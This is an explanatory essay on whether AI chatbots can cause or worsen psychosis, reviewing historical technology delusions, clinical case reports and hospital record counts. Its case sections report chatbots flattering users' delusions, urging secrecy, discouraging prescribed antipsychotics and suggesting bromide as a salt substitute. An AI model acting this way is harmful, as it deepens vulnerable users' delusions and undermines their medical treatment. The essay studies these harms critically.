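Radio and television reached almost everyone, so researchers could look for changes across many patients. Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008), in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, drew 120 records at random from first admissions for schizophrenia, ten for each decade. Delusions of outside control and delusions with technical themes became clearly more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. The increase was far greater after television, according to Mind Hacks' commentary on the study, *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008).

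Some of that increase may reflect a change in what doctors asked their patients. In the 1950s, the ideas of the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider spread in Slovenia. He had listed the symptoms he thought characteristic of schizophrenia, including the feeling that an outside force controls one's body or mind. The share of patients with symptoms from his list on record then rose markedly. Doctors may therefore have begun asking about control at about the time their patients began watching television.

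*Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital* (Cannon and Kramer, 2012) examined the records of 102 patients. Persecutory delusions and beliefs about being spied on were more common after 1950. These were the only themes that changed significantly, and the Cold War could explain both. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that delusions about radio, television and radar increased across the century.

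The largest modern study, by Burns and colleagues (2025), covers 228 adults treated at a Los Angeles day programme for psychosis between 2016 and 2024. Bokhari and colleagues report that 104 of the 201 patients with delusions (51.7 per cent) had delusions that involved new technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages on social media. The odds of such a delusion rose by about 15 per cent with each later year of admission. Over eight years that would triple the odds, but the margin of error runs from almost no change to a nearly ninefold rise. Staff may also have asked about these delusions more often as they became more aware of them. Nearly all the patients had already been in hospital at least once, so the study can't show what set off their first episodes.

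None of these three studies could have shown whether a technology made people ill, because each started with people who were already ill and examined what they believed. Škodlar and colleagues took ten records per decade, regardless of how many people the hospital had admitted. If 25 people in every 100,000 have a first episode each year and a new medium adds one more, cases rise by 4 per cent. That increase is too small for a single hospital to notice, and the extra patient's record would look like the others. The records are good evidence that technology shapes delusions. To show that it does nothing else, researchers would need to know how many people fell ill before and after it arrived.

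The existing figures are hard to interpret. *Rethinking Schizophrenia in the Context of the Person and Their Circumstances* revives an argument, first made systematically by the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey, that schizophrenia was rare before the eighteenth century and became more common with industrialisation. Torrey counts Matthews as the first unmistakable case. But many asylums were built in the nineteenth century, and their doctors recorded cases that would earlier have gone undocumented. Industrialisation also brought crowding and migration, so even a real increase would not necessarily be due to machines.

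### The internet, and some awkward cases

The best evidence that a technology can appear in a delusion without causing it comes from delusions about the internet, because some of the patients had never been online. Bokhari and colleagues cite reports of people who developed such delusions despite having no experience of computers. *Ever-present threats from information technology* notes that almost all the published patients were relatively unfamiliar with the technology. These patients had heard of the internet, much as Matthews had heard of magnetic fluids, and they used it to explain what they felt.

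In 2005 Vaughan Bell and colleagues described four patients with delusions about the internet. Mind Hacks' *Internet delusions* (2005), a post from the same research group, argues that such beliefs are easier to test than beliefs about spirits, whose powers have no limit. In one of the four cases, the patient and clinician went online together and disproved the belief.

Films, like devices, can supply the theme of a delusion. In 2012 the psychiatrist Joel Gold and his brother Ian, a philosopher, described five patients who believed someone was filming their lives and broadcasting them to the world. All five referred to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man in that position. The Golds regard the "Truman Show delusion" as a modern variant of familiar delusions of persecution, grandeur and reference (the belief that ordinary events carry a personal message).

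In a few cases, it is harder to argue that technology supplied only the content of the psychosis. In 2011, Uri Nitzan and colleagues in Israel described three people with no psychiatric history who became psychotic during intense online relationships with strangers. According to Bokhari and colleagues, the three were lonely or had recently lost someone, and they had little experience with technology.

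Three selected cases can't establish a cause. Loneliness or bereavement might have brought on the episodes without any website. But unlike a man who blames a microchip he has never seen, these patients were using the technology when they fell ill, and the strangers they met through it were answering them.

### When one person takes on another's delusion

People can also acquire a delusion from someone they know. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described this in 1877 as *folie à deux*, or madness shared by two. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, outlines a typical case, in which one person has an ordinary psychotic illness and a second, who lives with them and rarely talks to anyone else, comes to believe the same thing. For example, a widow with schizophrenia might tell her daughter every day that the neighbours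 are pumping gas through the wall. If the daughter has given up her job to look after her mother and sees nobody else, she might come to believe it within a year and start sealing the skirting boards with tape.

Lasègue and Falret thought this required a dominant partner and a more passive one, a long time living together in isolation, and a delusion that stayed plausible. Later reports broadly agree. The two are usually a married couple or close relatives and tend to have little contact with anyone else. Siblings, parents and children share genes with the person who first fell ill and may be vulnerable themselves, but inheritance can't explain cases between husband and wife.

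In *folie à deux*, separating the two people usually cures the one who took on the other's delusion, according to Astral Codex Ten. But some keep the delusion and need treatment themselves, and a few turn out to have a psychotic illness of their own. Even so, *folie à deux* is the best evidence from before chatbots that conversation can give a delusion to someone who didn't have one. It is rare and generally develops over a long time in a close relationship.

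Hudon and Stip suggest that a user and a chatbot may form a "digital folie à deux". The comparison is inexact, because a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is more likely that the user suggests an idea, the chatbot returns it in a slightly stronger form, and the exchange repeats until the user is convinced. Such a user resembles the widow in that the idea was his, and the daughter in that he hears it confirmed all day and has nobody to contradict it.

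A user who resembles the daughter should lose the belief fairly soon after the conversations stop, whereas one who resembles the widow has an illness that will continue without the chatbot. Stopping the conversations is an imperfect test of which case applies, because many brief psychoses clear up regardless of what the patient stops doing.

### When thousands of people share a strange belief

Social media has spread beliefs as odd as many delusions, yet psychiatrists never adopted "social media psychosis" as a diagnosis. Followers of QAnon, for example, believe that a secret ring of child abusers has captured American politics. Psychiatrists don't regard that belief as a delusion in itself, because so many people share it. Astral Codex Ten points out that a thousand people wouldn't count as psychotic for believing the same strange idea from social media, but all of them might if chatbots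 had persuaded each of a different one. Some of the apparent difference between the two technologies may therefore come from how psychiatrists define a delusion.

The definition does reflect a real difference, though. People who share a conspiracy theory have each other for company, and many of them hold jobs and talk happily about other things, whereas a person with a private delusion is alone in his belief, which is often about him personally.

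The two can also overlap. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which people prone to delusional thinking were more likely to accept conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and more resistant to changing their minds. A clinician writing in UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat* describes meeting patients who became absorbed in online conspiracy theories and then did things they would not otherwise have done. If that account is right, social media strengthened their beliefs as well as supplying a theme. But these patients were in psychiatric care, so their cases are not evidence that social media can make a healthy person ill.

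### Are chatbots different?

Carlbring and Andersson, who see the chatbot cases as familiar illness in a new setting, point out that books, films and music, as well as machines, have fed delusions. Researchers have also singled out earlier technologies as special. Škodlar and colleagues wondered whether television, which has pictures as well as sound, gave people more ways to imagine being influenced from outside than radio did. Another team proposed that delusions about implanted chips might be a new syndrome, but later authors have mostly treated them as a variant of an old one. In 2010 the German psychiatrists Hirjak and Fuchs gave four reasons why modern technology might be particularly suited to psychosis, most of which already applied to television: its workings are hidden, it removes distance, it easily produces illusions, and it makes mental processes seem like physical things.

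Radio and television could not reply, however. A woman who thought in 1960 that a newsreader was sending her messages had to find them in words meant for everyone. A chatbot would answer her, might refer to what she had told it the week before, and could agree that the messages were real. Hudon and Stip distinguish chatbots from earlier technologies by their constant feedback, their echoing of the user's mood and their round-the-clock availability. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* likewise treats continuous dialogue as a difference in kind.

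A chatbot may also fit easily into delusions because delusions often involve other beings. Pappa (2025) examined 205 descriptions of delusions in London health records and found that 83.4 per cent explicitly involved an illusory social agent, meaning a person or other being that the patient seemed to interact with. A radio listener had to imagine such a being behind the broadcast, whereas a chatbot user is already exchanging messages with something that writes like a person.

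Past worries about other media are weak evidence that chatbots are harmless, because nobody tested those worries by counting first episodes of psychosis among users and non-users. Bokhari and colleagues concede that it can be circular to say technology supplies only the content of delusions, because any new theme in patients' delusions can seem to confirm it. They suggest that researchers predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, but this would test only the claim about content. The strongest historical argument is that some patients had never used the technology they feared, and it doesn't apply to someone who has talked to a chatbot for hours a day.

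However, a chatbot's ability to reply doesn't show that its replies make anyone ill, and Hudon and Stip make no causal claim. *AI in Psychotherapy* takes a middle position, in which delusions about AI continue an old pattern but interactivity raises new concerns. This seems about right. Many people with delusions about AI would probably have had delusions about something else if chatbots didn't exist. But radio and television are poor guides to the effects of chatbots because they don't reply to the user. *Folie à deux* and the Israeli cases are closer precedents. They make it plausible that an isolated person could become deluded through conversation, though probably not often and perhaps only with some existing vulnerability.

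## Are there documented cases in people with no psychiatric history?

Clinicians have described only a handful of people, at least five, who became psychotic during or after chatbot use and had no psychiatric diagnosis on record. One of them had just taken psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine, and another had poisoned himself with bromide. The other three are a Danish student, a software developer and a woman who spent most of her day writing stories with an AI. The best-known patient, a young woman treated in San Francisco, is not among the five because she had several diagnoses before she used a chatbot.

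Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after starting a new medicine. In 1981 the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues turned the usual questions into a scored checklist. Four of them also apply to chatbots: whether the illness began after the exposure, whether it eased when the exposure stopped, whether it returned when the exposure resumed, and whether anything else could have caused it. If a woman develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic, and the rash fades when she stops the tablets and returns when she takes them again a year later, the antibiotic is almost certainly to blame. But if she also changed her washing powder each time, her doctor learns much less from the timing.

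### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient, Ms. A, who worked in medicine and understood how language models work, though she had never used a chatbot. She had never been psychotic or manic, but she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a stimulant (methylphenidate).

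After being on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). She asked some mundane questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left an AI copy of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that nobody could download his full consciousness, but it also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" as "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it replied, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

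A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions cleared completely, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and used it as a kind of therapist. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took the same antipsychotic and left after three days.

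Her psychosis eased when she stopped using the chatbot and came back after she resumed, but too many other things changed at the same time for this to be strong evidence that the chatbot caused it. In hospital she also slept, took an antipsychotic and came off the stimulant. Before the relapse she had also lost sleep, stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and her antidepressant, venlafaxine. The stimulant is a less likely cause than it seems, since Moran's team found no increased risk with methylphenidate. Venlafaxine may be a more likely one, because antidepressants can set off mania in people with unrecognised bipolar disorder, which her doctors had not ruled out.

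The second episode also counts against the idea that the chatbot's flattery was essential. By then ChatGPT was running a newer model, GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that her delusions returned largely without its encouragement.

The order of events in the first episode also makes the chatbot's role harder to judge. She had lost sleep before she opened the chatbot, and one of her early questions already contained the idea that her brother had left something for her to find. She became psychotic within a night or two of intense use, so her case offers little evidence about the effects of weeks of conversation. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat log that ChatGPT helped to form her delusions and was not just a passive object of them. The log supports this, because the replies supplied details such as the resurrection tools,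 but it doesn't show that she would have stayed well that week without those replies.

### The Danish student

The case with the least psychiatric history appeared in August 2026. The patient's psychiatrist published it with Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had first suggested in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions. The patient, a man in his twenties, was finishing a master's thesis in 2025. At first he used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him, and he began writing to it far more.

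Over about four weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He believed the movement could predict the stock market, and so protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States had just imposed. ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him.

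His family first noticed a change on a trip eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated, unusually talkative and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve a little, then got worse. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. He shouted from his balcony, compared himself to Churchill and contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help. That day his family took him to hospital.

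He had never been depressed or manic, and no one in his family had a serious mental illness. He had friends and a girlfriend, and his childhood had been happy. A physical examination and blood tests found nothing wrong. He drank a little and said he took no drugs, though his doctors don't list a drug screen among his tests. His psychiatrist later read the complete chat log and diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

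The timing mostly supports the view that the chatbot brought on the episode. If his intense use began with the diary, it started about a month before his family noticed anything. But the published summary counts only eight weeks of intense use, which would put its start at about the time of the trip. Uploading 200 pages of a diary might also have been an early sign of mania. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, makes a similar point in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

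The student was also under heavy stress. Besides the thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from his usual exercise. Events like these are associated with roughly three times the odds of a first psychotic episode. Stress could have caused his episode without the chatbot, or both could have contributed, since a worried man with a thesis to finish might well confide in a chatbot that was always available.

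His family said he slept less than usual on the trip, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours on most nights over the two months. If the watch was right, lost sleep didn't cause the episode. That would make the case unusually informative, because it would suggest that what ChatGPT wrote mattered, not just that it kept him awake. However, a watch can record lying still as sleep, an average of eight hours can include a few very short nights, and mania usually reduces the need for sleep.

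His recovery is even harder to interpret, because he kept writing to ChatGPT from the hospital ward and its replies continued to confirm his beliefs. His doctors saw his delusions weaken, and on the fifth day they discharged him as no longer psychotic. If they were right, he improved while still using ChatGPT, which counts against it as the cause. But he later told them that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after discharge, the delusions had gone. The published account gives no date for his last conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether he recovered because he stopped.

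Medication probably doesn't explain his recovery. He received one sedative injection against his will and never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. But manic episodes often end without treatment, so he might have recovered just as quickly regardless of how he used his phone.

The student is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His psychiatrist and Østergaard say they fully agree, although they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions that mentioned no known Danish cases, and he contacted a journalist. The article may have made him more certain, but it didn't give him the idea that ChatGPT was involved. He had already told the emergency department that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, though nobody there asked further. He knows better than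 anyone how the conversations felt, but he can't observe how he would have coped with his parents' illness without them.

Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time. This is encouraging, but seven months is too short to rule out a lasting vulnerability. According to the American psychiatric manual, more than 90 per cent of people who have one manic episode go on to have further episodes of mania or depression. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, he probably has bipolar disorder.

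ChatGPT very probably shaped and strengthened this man's delusions. It may well have brought on the episode too, and no other published case makes it more plausible that a chatbot did so. But he was under severe stress and at the usual age for a first manic episode, which would have looked much the same without ChatGPT.

### Østergaard's position

Østergaard's 2023 editorial was about people already prone to psychosis. He now argues that chatbots can help cause new delusions even in people who show little sign of being prone to psychosis. The Danish student's case is his main clinical evidence. It resembles an example he made up for the editorial, in which someone sits up all night with a chatbot, devises a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

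Østergaard deserves some credit for his prediction, because the resemblance to his invented patient shows that he understood what such a delusion would be about. The resemblance is weaker evidence about whether the chatbot caused one. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by 2025, and many people were writing to Østergaard about their experiences, so someone like his invented patient was likely to turn up eventually.

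Aarhus University reports that Østergaard wants case reports from clinicians who have examined the patient, interviews with people who have had such delusions, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. His group has also searched hospital records for cases of harm, but according to Aarhus University's *New research*, the search did not document a direct causal relationship.

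### Two more first episodes without drugs

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no history of psychiatric illness, drug misuse or neurological illness. Her mother had been depressed, but no one in the family was known to have had psychosis. About a year before she saw psychiatrists, she began talking to a chatbot about her marriage. She came to use it for several hours a day, often late at night, while she spoke less and less to her husband. The replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she decided he must be writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

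Her chatbot use came before the delusion, and it is easy to follow how the delusion grew out of it. But she was also short of sleep, caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, and under pressure about returning to a demanding job. She recovered over several weeks with an antipsychotic, more sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use, so it's impossible to tell which of them helped. Treuer and Incze raise the possibility that a developing psychosis led her to the chatbot. They don't quote the conversations, so it is unclear whether the chatbot ever endorsed her belief about her husband. Warm and fluent replies may have been enough to encourage the delusion even if it never did.

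The woman who wrote stories, whom her clinicians call Alice, was an immigrant in her early forties with no psychiatric history. She began using an AI storytelling platform to practise English. Within six months she was spending eight to ten hours a day on it. She had created dozens of connected characters, and the plots had turned from everyday life to demons. She knew it was fiction until a few days before she went into hospital. Then she began to hear voices that resembled her characters. At first they gave her trivial orders, such as to sit on the sofa. Eventually they told her to jump from a first-floor balcony to draw danger away from her child, and she jumped and was badly hurt.

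Alice had vulnerabilities that her psychiatric record didn't show. She had long been absorbed in fantasy, was isolated after migrating, and had what psychiatrists call cluster A personality traits, meaning she tended to be suspicious, eccentric or aloof. Such traits are more common in people who later develop schizophrenia. By the end, she was also sleeping only one or two hours a night. Her clinicians report that the insomnia came after she first heard voices but before the voices became persistent, so it could have been a trigger, a symptom or both. Her case also began with a story, which she treated as fiction for months, whereas the Danish student started with an idea about the real world that a chatbot then praised.

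### Drugs, fever and existing illness

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties and draws on a complete transcript of his conversation with the chatbot. Neither he nor his family had a known psychiatric history. At a party or similar event, he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, a gram of ketamine, some cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI.

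The conversation began after he took the drugs. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Even when he was in hospital, it suggested that he was having a spiritual experience that others might mistake for mania, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the medication at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

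Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, which seems right. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment once someone is psychotic. After the man recovered, he gave the same prompt to another company's model or a similar system and got a response suggesting that he speak to a doctor.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe similar interference. Their patient, aged 19, was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his tablets. He improved over about three months after switching to long-acting injections, which he couldn't skip from day to day.

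In two other reports, the patient's earlier history makes it hard to isolate the chatbot's role. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI. He had previously become psychotic after using drugs, and this time he was taking cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone and hardly sleeping. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots over three months. Their replies suggested that she had supernatural powers and falsely stated that someone she liked returned her feelings.

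The girl arrived at hospital with a mild fever after a week without sleep. She had been drinking energy drinks. She had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorder. About two months later she became depressed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She may have lost a lot of sleep by using the chatbot, since she recalled talking to it for five hours a night, but she was vulnerable well before she used it.

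### The man who replaced his salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was also hallucinating. They found that he had poisoned himself with sodium bromide, which he had used in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT, because he wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks as the bromide left his body, and he remained well after he stopped taking an antipsychotic.

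The cause of this psychosis is clearer than in any of the other cases because a blood test could measure it. ChatGPT's role is less certain because the man's doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. But he fell ill from swallowing bromide, which a badly written leaflet could also have led him to do, so the case doesn't help to show whether conversation can make someone delusional.

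### How the cases compare

The table lists the patients from the cleanest psychiatric history to the least clean.

| Patient | History | Did chatbot use come first? | When use stopped or resumed | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish student, twenties | No diagnosis, family history or known drug use | Probably, by about a month | Seemed to improve while still using it; date of stopping unknown | Family illness, thesis, first mania at a typical age |
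| Software developer, 30 | No diagnosis; mother had depression | Yes, by months | Better over weeks, with medicine and sleep | Lost sleep, marriage and work |
| Alice, early forties | No diagnosis, but suspicious or eccentric traits | Yes, by about six months | Not reported | Insomnia, isolation, personality |
| Man with bromide poisoning, 60 | No diagnosis | The advice came first | Better once he stopped taking bromide | Bromide explains the psychosis |
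| British man, thirties | No diagnosis or family history, but heavy drug use | No, the drugs came first | Better over weeks, with treatment and no drugs | Drugs, almost no sleep |
| Ms. A, 26 | No psychosis, but depression, anxiety and ADHD | By a night or two, after she had lost sleep | Better in a week; relapsed within three months of resuming | Lost sleep, medicines, possible bipolar disorder |
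| Girl, 13 | Earlier anxiety and low mood; mood disorder in family | Yes, by up to three months | Better over three weeks, with medicine | Bipolar disorder, infection, insomnia |
| Man, 19 | Social anxiety, then psychosis | No | Better over three months, with injections | Psychosis already under way |
| Man, 41 | Earlier drug-induced psychosis | Unclear | Not reported | Cannabis, hormones, lost sleep |

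None of these patients is known to have recovered after giving up the chatbot and changing nothing else. Doctors can't reasonably test whether stopping alone is enough, since they would have to withhold treatment from a psychotic patient. Only Ms. A's doctors describe what happened when a patient went back to heavy use, and her medicines and sleep had also changed.

Published totals can overstate the amount of clinical evidence. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) refer to 35 cases, but these are 35 sources, including opinion articles and a survey of students. They also mention another series, by Altinisik and colleagues, of three autistic patients who got much worse during heavy chatbot use. The reported problems included mania with psychotic features that led to three hospital stays. Two of the patients were teenagers,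 and one of the three died by suicide.

### What press accounts and lawsuits add

Journalists have described many more cases than doctors have. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a review that found 36 cases in the media, mostly men, whose problems appeared anywhere from less than two days to several months after they began using a chatbot. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discuss five press cases, including "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history. She first asked ChatGPT for advice about her marriage and later came to believe in interdimensional "guardians". In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, 54, recalls going to the beach for a date with Aven, supposedly another writer from Los Angeles, who never came.

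Such accounts show that the clinical cases are not isolated, and some quote the conversations at length. But Torous warns that they may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. The most notorious stories also tend to be about people with a psychiatric history. Østergaard has singled out two with fatal outcomes, both about men who had been mentally ill before. One man, aged 35, believed he had found a conscious being called Juliet in ChatGPT. The other, aged 56, had a chatbot called "Bobby" that confirmed his suspicions of the people around him.

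*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, most of them negative, to the New York Times. One forensic psychiatrist said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people charged with violent crimes whom she had assessed in a year. Her expert judgement is about delusions getting stronger, not about how they began.

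In November 2025, seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleged that it had caused severe psychological harm, including psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers have little reason to dwell on a client's earlier psychiatric problems. If such a case goes further, each side can demand documents from the other. Experts on both sides could then examine complete chat logs alongside full medical records, a combination few case reports have had.

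### What one case can prove

Case reports have sometimes been enough to expose a dangerous drug. In 1961 doctors noticed that babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide were being born with severely shortened limbs. The defect was otherwise so rare that a small cluster of cases was alarming, and the link soon proved real. The bromide case, by contrast, is convincing because the poison was still in the man's blood.

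It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused someone's delusions, because first psychotic episodes are fairly common, many occur in people with no psychiatric record, and no test can detect a chatbot's effect in the patient. The closest substitute for a test is a chat log. It can show what the person believed on a given day, whether the user or the chatbot first raised the idea, and how the chatbot responded, but not how the person would have been without the chatbot.

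Like the meditation reports, the published cases are a selected group. The Danish student's case was worth publishing because his psychiatric history was so clean, while a student with the same family troubles and chatbot habit who stayed well would not be written up. These reports therefore can't show whether there is a risk, or how large it is.

A single case could still be stronger than any published so far. It would need a complete chat log, a drug test, and dated evidence, such as messages to friends, of the person's mood, sleep and beliefs before the heavy use began. The person would have to recover after stopping the chatbot and before receiving any other treatment. Doctors would then have to follow them for years to see whether the illness came back without chatbot use.

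## How often does it happen, and how much would be coincidence?

Case reports can't show how common AI-associated psychosis is, but since 2025 hospital researchers, OpenAI, a blogger and a professional society have each tried to count cases more systematically. Their figures vary from about 1 in 100,000 people a year to 7 in 10,000 users in a single week, mainly because they counted different things. None of them compared chatbot users with similar non-users, so none can show how many cases chatbots caused.

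### Two searches of hospital records

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports the most detailed count, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues searched the records of all 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". After they excluded records unrelated to AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis, 73 people remained. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of these patients had AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

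Twenty-eight in 215,712 is 0.013 per cent, or about 1 in 7,700. The share must be higher among patients with psychosis, because the total includes people in treatment for depression, anxiety and other conditions who were never psychotic.

The raters also gave each of the 28 cases one of the four roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed. Лищук (2026) reports 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and one co-author in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. The three catalyst cases amount to about 1 in 72,000 patients.

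With so few cases, the true share of catalysts among such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent. Nobody has validated the rating scheme clinically, and the raters relied on notes that doctors wrote while treating patients rather than investigating causes. If a doctor wrote that a man became convinced of a conspiracy while using ChatGPT, a rater couldn't tell whether he had begun to suspect one a month earlier.

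Seventeen of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode. The raters found only three catalysts, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients must have received another rating, usually amplifier. This was possible because the researchers counted an episode as a first one if staff had recorded the chatbot use when the patient first came in with psychotic symptoms, which may have been months after the symptoms began.

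Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model notable for its sycophancy. Vanderbilt recorded about one case every four months before the release and one a month after it. But ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from about 100 million in late 2023 to 800 million two years later, and doctors had more reason to ask about it and record the answer. The timing is therefore weak evidence that this model was more dangerous than earlier ones.

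*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes in detail a similar search by Østergaard's group in Denmark. The group searched more than ten million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT", which the group got by asking ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

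Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, but only 11 of them had worsening delusions. Six had asked about methods of self-harm or had worse suicidal thoughts, and five had used the chatbot to fixate on calories. A few others had worsening mania or used the chatbot compulsively. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

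Eleven patients in 54,000 is about 1 in 4,900, not far from Vanderbilt's figure. Both studies could find only cases that staff had written down, which may explain part of the agreement. Danish psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots, and a search for "ChatGPT" would miss a patient who used another company's product. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in such notes over time reflects greater awareness among staff.

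The region in the Danish study has about 1.4 million residents. At the usual rate, about 1,000 of them would probably have had a first psychotic episode during the study. Even if all 11 patients with worsening delusions were among them, which is unlikely, the notes would link a chatbot to about 1 per cent of first episodes. If staff recorded only one in ten such cases, the share would be about 10 per cent.

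### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI can examine conversations directly instead of relying on doctors to ask patients about them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, so 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people.

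That doesn't mean 560,000 people were psychotic. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 users in every million are psychotic or manic in a given week. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 6 in every 10,000 of the other users would flag about 690 people per million, or 0.07 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of them would be neither psychotic nor manic. These error rates are invented, but they show that a small change in a detector's accuracy could change the estimate severalfold. OpenAI says its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

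Some users would also have been ill before they started using ChatGPT. About 0.28 per cent of people worldwide have schizophrenia, according to a 2018 estimate by Fiona Charlson and colleagues. If people with schizophrenia used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, and a quarter of them showed symptoms in their chats in a given week, they alone would account for all of the 0.07 per cent.

The figure could also be too low, because a cheerful man who believes he has found a new law of physics may look like an enthusiastic amateur until he gives up his job, while a frightened man who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts is easy to recognise. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, since many of the same people would appear week after week. OpenAI's estimate is useful for deciding how many conversations need careful handling, but it provides almost no evidence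 of how many people a chatbot has made ill.

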